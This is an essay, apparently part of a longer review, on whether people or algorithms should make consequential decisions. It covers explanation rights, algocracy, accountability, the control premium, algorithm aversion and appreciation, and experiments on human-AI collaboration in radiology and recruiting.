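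Human officials don't always listen, though, and a manager who approves files without reading them can't respond to anything in them. Language models have also narrowed the difference between people and machines, because an applicant can now explain a gap in employment in plain words and the model may change its answer. Philosophers can dispute whether the model has responded to a reason, but an applicant may not care if the alternative is a hurried clerk. The argument that people can respond to reasons still works well against a fixed score with no appeal, which is how many institutions use these systems.

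A more developed argument concerns explanation. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a computer model that evaluated teachers and informed decisions about whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, compares them to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever naming the charge. Both lack what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, adjusting one's behaviour to them and contesting mistakes. The argument is roughly this:

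1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they can't avoid an institution that has power over their prospects.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
3. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
4. So these institutions owe people explanations.

Evidence of unfair treatment would not be enough for most people to challenge a decision. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it unless they also knew why the employers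 thought the test relevant to the job.

The explanation doesn't have to be technical. An Australian government program that looked for welfare fraud spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a fruit picker earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, the program would treat the picker as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including fortnights without work, and might demand repayment of benefits that the picker had properly received. A one-sentence description of the rule is enough to expose this mistake. Vredenburgh therefore asks institutions to describe their rules at a high level and give the reasons for them, with free expert help for people who need it.

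That works less well for a very complex model. Developers can build a simpler set of rules that imitates it, but the rules will get some cases wrong, and are more likely to do so for people with unusual lives. *No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, including an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision.

The most common reply is that human decision-makers are opaque too. A judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and a doctor may not know why a patient "looks ill". Vredenburgh agrees that bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms, and applies the right to explanation to any institution that people can't avoid. She also thinks explanations may be easier to provide for algorithms, because researchers have built tools for producing them. So the argument, if it succeeds, favours decision-makers that can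 explain their decisions, whether they are people or machines.

A less accurate decision also wrongs people. If even a quarter of the reduction in jailing estimated for New York is real, thousands of people went to jail because judges ranked defendants badly. Vredenburgh considers a burden tolerable only if one can justify it to each person affected. It would be hard to justify a worse ranking to a jailed defendant by saying that a human produced it. Courts may be able to avoid choosing between accuracy and human agency by combining an accurate model with reasons and an appeal, but where they can't, the defendant's liberty has to count for a great deal.

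### Rule by algorithm

Governments can force people to obey, so many philosophers hold them to a stricter standard than private firms. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. The argument borrows from the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes were all that made power legitimate, and some group were better at finding them, that group should apparently rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because a government must justify its power with reasons that the people under it can understand. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts:

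1. Legitimate public decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both.
3. So it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on whatever shelf has space. Unrelated goods sit side by side, and workers can't find anything unless the software directs them. Everyone understands that the purpose is to save space and time, but nobody can follow the arrangement. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could make tax enforcement or criminal justice just as hard to follow. Citizens should be able to examine the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, and not just know that it does so, though they need not see every line of code.

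Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results counted, a court could mistreat a witness whenever doing so produced more accurate evidence. Procedure is not enough either, because a respectful process does not excuse terrible decisions. An automated system may catch more tax evaders and be less prone to bias than officials are, so a government has to weigh those gains against what citizens lose in understanding, rather than simply scrap the system.

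Danaher does not expect human review to solve the problem either. Reviewers may not understand the system, and if a few specialists do, courts and citizens will depend on what those specialists tell them. Rule by experts would then replace rule by algorithm. People already defer to experts on most public questions, but Danaher regards this as a compromise we should escape if we can, and worries that data-mining will widen the gap between the experts and everyone else.

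Volkov (2025) objects in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes power illegitimate only when it leads to other wrongs, such as violations of the public's rights, and that algorithms don't seem to have the duties towards the public that human rulers have. Volkov concludes that opponents of algocracy need a different argument. They might start from the officials who install and use the system, who certainly have such duties and still have them after buying the software. More generally, *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it.

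The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a narrower argument, which MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises. He argues that those who govern must exercise power in a way that people can widely know about and challenge, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. An automated office with published rules and a working appeal might therefore meet this requirement, while a secretive ministry staffed entirely by people would not.

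### Someone to answer for it

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI experts at the Vatican that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", as Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. He also opposed legal personhood for AI systems because it could leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*.

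The underlying argument is that a person must oversee the decision because someone must answer for a serious harm and a machine can't. Answering for a decision means giving reasons for it, accepting blame and putting things right, and punishing or shaming a credit model seems pointless. But that doesn't mean the answerable person must approve each case. The company that built the system or the agency that chose to use it could answer instead, and the Pope himself places responsibility with the systems' human creators.

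Requiring a person to approve each case can even make responsibility harder to assign. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC's summary, the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of its flight, but American regulations hold the pilots responsible throughout, and courts have consistently upheld this.

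The same could happen in an office. The manager who has time to examine only one file in five still signs them all. If an unexamined file turns out badly, the signature makes it easy to blame the manager, who had little control over the result. The people who set the caseload and bought the software may escape attention. The person affected by the decision gains little from the signature, because the manager can't explain a decision that the machine in effect made.

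Defenders of oversight can say that this manager was never overseeing anything. The Pope asked for effective and informed oversight, which would require time, knowledge and the power to refuse. That is a fair answer, but such oversight is much more expensive, and an organisation that wants a human reviewer mainly for legal cover has little reason to pay for it. Some laws give people a right to human review, but whether they secure anything better is a separate question. If an organisation can't give the reviewer real control, it would be more honest to hold the organisation responsible and leave the reviewer out.

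### If the machine never made a mistake

If a machine predicted every outcome correctly, the broken-leg argument would disappear, and so would the argument that people notice changes the machine misses. Both arguments are already weaker than in Meehl's day, because machines can process more kinds of records and developers can update the machines more often.

The argument about goals would still hold if the machine were more accurate, and might become more urgent. Accuracy is only how well a machine predicts the target someone has chosen. A perfect forecast of medical costs would still have sent too few sick Black patients to the extra-care programme.

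Greater accuracy also doesn't answer the arguments from explanation and legitimacy. If a court convicted only the guilty but kept its laws secret, people would still be unable to obey them. Machines whose reasons people can follow and dispute would help address these arguments. Accuracy doesn't remove the need for responsibility either, because a machine with a perfect forecast could still carry out a harmful policy, and someone would have to answer for that policy.

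These surviving arguments require people to choose the goals, publish the rules, hear appeals and accept responsibility, but they don't require a person to decide each case. A government could meet those requirements while a machine handled the ordinary cases. The clearest exception is a decision about one's own life. If a machine could predict exactly how long a patient would live with each treatment, the patient would still have to decide whether the extra months were worth spending in hospital.

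## How much accuracy will people give up to keep control?

Suppose someone turns down a forecast that is right 80% of the time and relies on their own judgement, which is right 75% of the time. They may wrongly think their judgement is just as good, or they may know it's worse and want to decide anyway. They are giving up accuracy to keep control only in the second case. An experiment that measures how much accuracy people will give up for control therefore has to record what they believe as well as what they choose.

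### The control premium

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a quiz to measure beliefs separately from choices. Participants, mostly students, looked at each logic question for 15 seconds and estimated their chance of answering it correctly. They made the same estimate for an anonymous partner, who had different questions. Then they chose to bet on either themselves or their partner, and the bet paid $20 if that person answered one of their own questions correctly.

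Anyone who cared only about money would pick the bet with the higher estimated chance of winning. Going by their own estimates, participants should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), gives 59.9% instead of 64.9%, which would make the gap much smaller. Both versions report that the average participant gave up an estimated 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control. In the earlier version, this control premium is $0.62 to $1.19 a bet, equivalent to accepting a chance of winning the $20 prize that is 3 to 6 percentage points lower.

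The premium varied a lot between participants. The most common premium was zero, but more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to give up control. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) also found large differences between people in a big online sample. The premium hardly shrank when Owens and colleagues gave participants more information about the partner's ability, so unfamiliarity with the partner doesn't seem to explain it.

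In the experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013), a "principal" could keep the right to run a project or hand it to an "agent", who might prefer a different version of the project. Whoever held the right chose the version and paid for a level of effort, which set the chance of success. The principal named the lowest effort by the agent at which they would hand over the right. At exactly that effort, the principal should find keeping the right and giving it up equally attractive.

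Each option then amounts to a lottery, with some chance of a payoff. Later the experimenters showed the principal both lotteries again, without mentioning the agent or the project, and found out how much certain money each was worth to the principal. If $V$ is that amount, then

$$V(\text{control lottery}) + \text{value of deciding} = V(\text{delegation lottery}).$$

Someone who values only the money should value the two lotteries equally, but principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more on average. If keeping control led to a lottery worth 100, they would hand over the project only for one worth about 117. A dislike of risk can't explain the difference, because the same person valued both lotteries. The premium appeared in all ten versions of the game and grew with the amount at stake. It was also larger when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, even though delegation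 was then less of a threat.

Both experiments measured reluctance to depend on another person. Someone who resents another person's power might not mind relying on a formula.

### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied people choosing between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. People were less willing to use the algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. This looks more like a mistaken belief about future accuracy than a deliberate choice to give up accuracy for control.

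Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey came closer to measuring the wish for control in their next paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They paid people for accurate forecasts and let them use either their own or those of an imperfect algorithm. More people chose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* offers the explanation that people want to have contributed to the result. If so, a firm could make an algorithm more popular with its staff by giving them a control that changes almost nothing, which would leave them very little real authority.

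Reluctance to use algorithms may lead to worse forecasts outside the laboratory. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer errors, though this may be because better-run firms are more likely to use algorithms.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite attitude in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants generally gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports that 88% of participants in one of Logg, Minson and Moore's experiments preferred an algorithm's recommendation to a human's. But this appreciation weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, and among people with forecasting experience.

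These results conflict less than their names suggest. The people who rejected algorithms had usually seen them fail, or would have had to give up their own judgement. Those who welcomed them had seen no failures, were often comparing the algorithm with a stranger, and could still ignore its advice. Schaap and Bosse add that in some earlier studies participants were told less about the algorithm's ability than about the human's, which favoured the human, and that people respond differently to imaginary choices than to real ones. On this evidence, most people have no fixed dislike of algorithms, but many are reluctant to give up their own judgement and are quick to reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

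### What an adjustable algorithm costs

If people are more willing to use an algorithm they can adjust, it matters how their adjustments affect accuracy. Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each teenager, such as favourite subject and family background, and earned more for better predictions. They could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and chose human recommendations that almost matched the model's.

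Participants who had to submit the recommendation unchanged chose the model 66% of the time, which is evidence against a general aversion to algorithms. Those who could adjust the recommendation chose the model more often, by 7 percentage points. They were also more confident in their predictions (48 on a 100-point scale, against 41), but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The larger the error in a recommendation, the less likely they were to change it, and the less they changed it when they did. In a summary on the Oxford Business Law Blog, Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed to act as an emergency brake. Even so, the vast majority of participants thought a person should almost always monitor an algorithm's decisions.

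Human oversight was hard in this test because participants had no facts that the model lacked and never learned how their earlier predictions had turned out. The model's worst errors were probably on teenagers whose results didn't fit their profiles, so its bad recommendations would have looked sensible. A teacher who knew the teenager might have caught some of these errors.

The experiment also couldn't show the main benefit of wider use, because the human recommendations were as good as the model's. In practice people who reject an algorithm often fall back on something worse. Suppose that a share $u$ of forecasters use a fixed algorithm and a larger share $u'$ use an adjustable one. Their own average error is $h$, the algorithm's is $a$, and their adjustments add $c$ to it. Letting them adjust lowers the overall error if

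$$(u'-u)(h-a) > u'c.$$

Suppose forecasters are off by an average of 20 points on their own and the algorithm by 15, and allowing adjustments raises the algorithm's use from 50% to 70%. If the adjustments add 1 point of error, the overall average error falls from 17.5 to 17.2. If they add 2 points, it rises to 17.9. Dietvorst and colleagues found a net gain in accuracy in their experiments, where the algorithm was better than the participants. But an employer who can require everyone to use the algorithm unadjusted gets an average error of 15, so the accuracy argument for adjustments depends on people being free to refuse the algorithm or knowing something it doesn't.

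### Investments and dates

Schaap and Bosse varied control and outcomes separately. Each participant compared a human expert with an algorithm and rated which they preferred on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant "definitely the algorithm". The expert and the algorithm could each either leave the final say to the participant or act automatically, and the promised result of each could be better or worse. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples add up to 631.

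| Experiment | Participants | Better and worse result | Variation in ratings explained by the result | Variation explained by control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 21% or 3% return | 46% | 3% |
| Investment of a real £1 | 210 | 21% or 3% return | 46% | Under 1% |
| Imagined dating service | 210 | 95% or 75% accuracy in matching | 18% | 28% |

Control mattered little when the investment was hypothetical, and it had no statistically significant effect when people had real money to invest. For dating, giving the participant the final say raised the algorithm's rating by 1.7 points, more than the 1.3 points added by raising its accuracy from 75% to 95%.

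Comparing the two columns exaggerates the contrast between investing and dating, because a return seven times as high is a much bigger improvement than 20 extra points of accuracy. But control also had a larger absolute effect in dating, since the final say added only 0.5 points to the algorithm's rating in the imagined investment. That fits the argument that autonomy matters most in decisions about one's own life. Most people also know something about whom they'd like to meet, whereas someone who can't judge a one-minute stock trade gains little from having the final say over it.

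When both options gave participants the same control, they preferred the human only for dating, and only slightly.

### Advisers, delegates and everyday tasks

In the bargaining game run by Zhu and colleagues, players preferred an AI Advisor to a Delegate that traded for them, although the Delegate seemed to bring larger gains. Groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the maximum possible gain. Access to the Delegate added about 8 points, while access to the Advisor added less than 1. However, the groups without AI came from an earlier study, and the Delegate's effect is not statistically significant after correcting for tests of three forms of assistance.

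Players who preferred the Advisor were probably passing up money, since their bonuses depended on their gains. But they may not have known it, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell them that the AI traded better than people do, so their choice doesn't show how much money they would knowingly have given up for control. Each turn was also limited to 60 seconds, and the AI took about ten seconds to respond, which left players with an Advisor or a Coach less time to consider its suggestion. Some of them may have ignored good advice because they were in a hurry.

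Players' behavior also differed from their stated preferences. More than twice as many players wanted the Advisor for future games as wanted the Delegate, but during the games 72% used the Advisor for at least one proposal and 65% used the Delegate.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) covers a wider range of activities. In this survey, 289 American adults who had used AI each rated nine tasks from a list of 45 that included booking travel, managing money and coping with distress. They said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if the system could do all of it. Most answers fell between "none" (16%) and "the entire amount" (15%). People were most willing to hand over communication, where 25% of answers gave the AI the whole task. For mental health and emotional support, 32% of answers gave it none.

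Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much automation respondents wanted. A one-point increase in trust was associated with a 0.47-point increase in desired automation, on a five-point scale. A one-point increase in worry that life would become less fulfilling was associated with a decrease of only 0.08 points. Respondents may therefore be reluctant more because they doubt the AI's competence than because they want to do things themselves, although people who like automation for other reasons may also report more trust. Respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, so some of the reluctance may fade with experience.

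Respondents also described in their own words how they wanted the AI to work. They asked it to carry out the task itself in 48% of these answers, and explicitly asked to review, approve or make the final decision in only 9%. Many who asked for "help" probably assumed they would still decide. The sample was also friendly to AI, with 62% reporting a positive attitude.

### Who pays for the control?

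Surveys probably overstate how much people would give up for control, since its effect on investors disappeared when Schaap and Bosse used real money. But Owens and colleagues and Bartling and colleagues both found that participants gave up some of their earnings to keep control. For an impersonal task, a reasonable guess is that people would give up a few percentage points of accuracy on average. The stakes in these experiments were small, however, and Bartling and colleagues found that people gave up more money for control as the stakes rose, so the same percentage may not apply to surgery or a prison sentence.

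Owens and colleagues question whether the money people give up to keep control is a loss. Betting on a worse answer out of overconfidence is a mistake, but someone who knows the odds and still prefers to decide may have spent the money well, just as people spend money on other things they enjoy.

That defence works only when people pay for their own control. A doctor who rejects a diagnostic tool that is 5 points more accurate will misdiagnose 50 more patients in every thousand, and it's the patients who suffer. Since the doctor bears little of the cost, the premiums that people pay out of their own earnings may understate how much accuracy professionals would give up. (What professionals actually do when they can override a machine is a matter for field studies.)

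In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe a survey of about 4,000 people who imagined being the subject of a decision and chose whether a human or an algorithm would make it. Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm. When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% chose the more accurate one. When they had no information about accuracy, 65% chose the human.

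Their answers also varied with the decision. For a bank loan, 58.4% chose the algorithm, but 56% wanted a human to decide whether they should pay a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. Bambauer and Risch attribute the difference to the higher stakes, although a court case differs from a loan in other ways, including the chance to explain oneself to a judge.

Price could outweigh accuracy for some respondents. When an error-prone algorithm cost the same as a human of unknown accuracy, 26% chose the algorithm, but 42% did when it was cheaper. Respondents also tended to stay with the decision-maker that the survey had randomly assigned to them at the start. Of those assigned an algorithm, 62% kept it, and 58% of those assigned a human did the same. If a bank sends every application to an algorithm unless the customer objects, most customers may therefore appear to prefer the algorithm partly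 because it is the default.

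## Does a person with machine advice decide better than either alone?

When a person has the final say, overruling the machine lowers accuracy if the machine is right and raises it if the machine is wrong. To find out which happens more, an experiment has to measure the performance of people alone, the machine alone, and people with the machine's advice on the same task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that reported all three measurements.

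The results are on a common scale called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for small samples. On average, people did much better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people without it. But there was no synergy on average, because people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23).

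Machine advice that improves people's decisions can be worth having even if the machine alone would do at least as well. For example, if the law forbids a hospital to let software diagnose patients by itself, the relevant comparison is between doctors who have the software's help and doctors who don't.

### Hotel reviews and birds

The average combines opposite effects. People with AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

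| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI on it. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has mixed up two species, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. This is a hypothesis that the experiments didn't test directly. If it is right, synergy should become rarer as AI improves, because people will outperform AI on fewer tasks.

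Generative AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, which date from 2020 to mid-2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35).

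The synergy figure rests on only 171 comparisons from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. When the team left out eight outlying experiments, the figure shrank to −0.20. It may also slightly understate how well the pair does. The pair is compared with the person or the AI, whichever scored higher alone, and the higher of two measured scores tends to overstate true ability because it is partly due to chance. This bias should be small when the AI is far ahead.

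The augmentation figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. The results also varied widely, and about 93% of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular office. The averages also mix gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. The AI agents may have made errors that the researchers missed, because they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The figures don't show what happens to people's skills after months of working this way.

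### Four ways to disagree

If people keep their answer whenever the machine agrees with them, whether a person with machine advice decides better than either alone depends on the cases where they disagree. If only one of them can be right, there are four possibilities.

| Person's own judgement | Machine's advice | Final decision is right | Final decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The advice corrects the person | The person rejects good advice |
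| Right | Wrong | The person corrects the machine | The person accepts bad advice |

As in broken-leg cases, a person with machine advice can beat the machine alone only if they correct its mistakes more often than they reject its good advice. They can beat their own unaided decisions only if the advice corrects them more often than it misleads them. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive formal conditions for synergy from these patterns in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*

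A careful person with machine advice can still do worse than the machine alone. Suppose that in 100 cases the machine is right in 90 and a doctor working alone is right in 80. They disagree in 22 cases, of which the machine has 16 right and the doctor 6. After seeing the machine's advice, the doctor correctly overrules it in 5 of those 6 cases, but also wrongly rejects it in 6 of the 16. The final decisions are right in 89 cases, nine more than the doctor would have got right alone but one fewer than the machine would have.

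AThe more accurate the machine, the harder it is for a person to improve on its decisions, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good advice to reject. People may also become less inclined to intervene. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap", and found it in an analysis of seven clinical case studies. They also found that doctors and AI together could still do better than either alone despite some automation bias, as long as they tended to make different mistakes.

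Automation neglect makes people reject good advice more often, and automation bias makes them accept bad advice more often. But a single wrong decision doesn't prove either. Someone whose own judgement is weaker should usually follow advice that is right 90% of the time, and will still sometimes be wrong. To identify bias or neglect, researchers have to compare the weight people gave the advice with the weight they should have given it.

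### Radiologists with a better machine

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimated probability of each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray.

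The contextual information in this experiment was the patient's history. A cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests for only some patients, so the researchers faced the selective labels problem that also arose with bail. They used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the standard, so "accuracy" here means agreement with these experts, who might sometimes be wrong.

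By that measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's would have beaten 86% of them, so using both could have improved accuracy. The clinical history reduced the average error by 4%, but the AI's advice produced no significant improvement on average, and readings took about 4% longer with it.

The radiologists did use the AI's advice. When they could see its estimates, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. The advice helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but it made readings worse when the AI gave an intermediate one, and these effects roughly cancelled out. It also helped radiologists who had been uncertain and harmed those who had been correctly confident that nothing was wrong. Bonus payments for accuracy made no significant difference.

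The harm from machine advice is harder to explain than the lack of benefit, because someone who weighs extra information properly should decide at least as well with it as without it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The explanation that Agarwal and colleagues propose is easiest to follow in odds. If one patient in ten has a condition, the odds are 1 to 9. A sign that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%.

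Now suppose that a doctor's reading of an X-ray multiplies the odds by 4, and that the AI's reading, taken by itself, would also multiply them by 4. If the two readings are independent (strictly, if their errors are unrelated), the doctor should multiply twice:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 4\times 4=\frac{16}{9},$$

which is a probability of 64%. But if the AI's result reflects only the shadow that the doctor has already noticed, it adds nothing. The odds stay at 4 to 9 and the probability at 31%. The doctor sees the same number on the screen either way, and to use it correctly has to know how far the AI's evidence overlaps with their own.

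Most real cases are in between. The radiologists and the AI examined the same image, so their readings overlapped a lot, but the AI also caught things that people missed.

To measure how the radiologists dealt with this, the researchers had some of them read the same X-rays with and without the AI, mostly with gaps of at least two weeks so that they would forget its earlier estimates. They then fitted a model in which

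$$\log O_{\text{final}} = b\,\log L_{\text{AI}} + d\,\log O_{\text{own}}.$$

Here $O_{\text{own}}$ is the odds the radiologist would give without the AI, $L_{\text{AI}}$ is the factor by which the AI's reading multiplies them, and $O_{\text{final}}$ is the resulting odds. Someone who weighs everything correctly has $b = d = 1$ and adjusts $L_{\text{AI}}$ for any overlap. Automation bias means $b > d$, and automation neglect means $b < d$.

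The best-fitting version had $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, which is strong automation neglect. In this version, the radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, a second mistake that the researchers call signal dependence neglect.

In the example, a doctor with these habits would treat the AI's factor of 4 as about 1.4 and arrive at 41%. That is far too low if the readings are independent, and too high if the AI has only detected the same shadow the doctor saw. Telling the doctor to trust the AI more would improve the estimate in the first case but worsen it in the second.

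Automation neglect can't explain the harm by itself. A doctor who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, so any change the advice makes to the doctor's decision is an improvement. Ignoring the overlap is worse because it can push an estimate the wrong way.

A doctor might see a worrying shadow on an image and put the chance of disease at 60%, while an AI working from the same image puts it at 30%. Only 10% of patients have the disease, so a doctor who treats the AI's 30% as separate evidence will see it as support and raise the estimate above 60%. But the AI's figure already reflects the shadow. If patients who have both a shadow like this and the disease usually get a much higher figure from the AI, then 30% is evidence against the disease, and the doctor should lower the estimate.

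Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates after seeing it, although a correct calculation would have lowered them. The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of readings, someone who ignored the overlap would adjust their estimate in the wrong direction.

The model depends on strong assumptions, such as that the probabilities a radiologist reports for different conditions capture all the information the radiologist and the AI have in common. The finding that uncertain advice made readings worse doesn't depend on the model, because it comes directly from the experiment. Given how the radiologists actually used the advice, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who can't see its estimate (a form of selective automation).

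The AI was also an academic system from 2019 that couldn't read the clinical history. A current model could probably read the history too, which would make its evidence more useful but increase the overlap with the doctor's.

### Who gains, and whether neglect lasts

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data to see who they were. The reanalysis used a wider set of 15 findings, on which average accuracy rose by half a percentage point with AI. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more, as one might expect, because they had more errors to correct. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more.

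That makes sense if what matters is knowing when one is likely to be wrong. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time but always feels certain can't tell when to defer to the AI. The differences were small, though. A radiologist one standard deviation better at matching confidence to accuracy gained about half a point more. The results are also only correlational, so they don't show that training people to judge their own confidence would help.

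Automation neglect may fade with experience. The radiologists in the experiment had practised with the AI's output on only fifty example X-rays. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The drop could mean that they had learned when the AI was right or that they had stopped checking.

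### Recruiters and effort

To weigh a machine's advice, a person needs their own judgement to compare it with, and forming one takes effort. That effort may not seem worthwhile if the machine is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which a better machine leads to worse decisions because people put in less effort.

In a simplified version, a recruiter who studies an application carefully always reaches the right answer, but the effort is worth it only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. With a machine that is right 75% of the time, careful study adds 25 points, so the recruiter does the work and gets everything right. If the machine improves to 85%, study adds only 15 points, so the recruiter just accepts the advice and the firm's accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

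To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others used one of three versions and were told in the instructions how accurate it was. Recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, and only the other 32 counted. The estimates in the table adjust for differences between the recruiters.

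| Advice | Recruiters' decisions that were right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 seconds |
| AI that was right 75% of the time | 75% | 30 seconds |
| AI that was right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds |
| AI that was always right | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, which fits the theory. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the difference is better described as the weaker AI slowing people down than as the better one making them lazy. Despite the extra time, recruiters with the weaker AI didn't open significantly more parts of the application.

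The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored the decisions on a ten-point scale that gave more credit for confident right answers. On that scale, recruiters with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was only marginally significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate. The instructions also gave more than different percentages. They described the better AI as having performed "very well" and the weaker one only "well", so it is unclear which difference the recruiters responded to.

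Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply accepted its advice, but they were right only 74% of the time. If anything, people in this experiment intervened too much. This was clearest among the recruiters with the perfect AI. They had been told that it was right more than 99% of the time and had tried it on eight applications with feedback, yet they still got about 15% of their decisions wrong. Since that AI made no mistakes, they made all of those errors by rejecting good advice.

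Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort leads to the right answer. These recruiters were right only 72% of the time working alone, and they had no private information about the candidates, so extra effort couldn't achieve much. The model is more plausible where a person can find out something that the machine can't, such as whether Professor Glotz has broken his leg. A doctor who stops examining patients because the software is good would miss the facts that justify involving a doctor.

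### Losing "I don't know"

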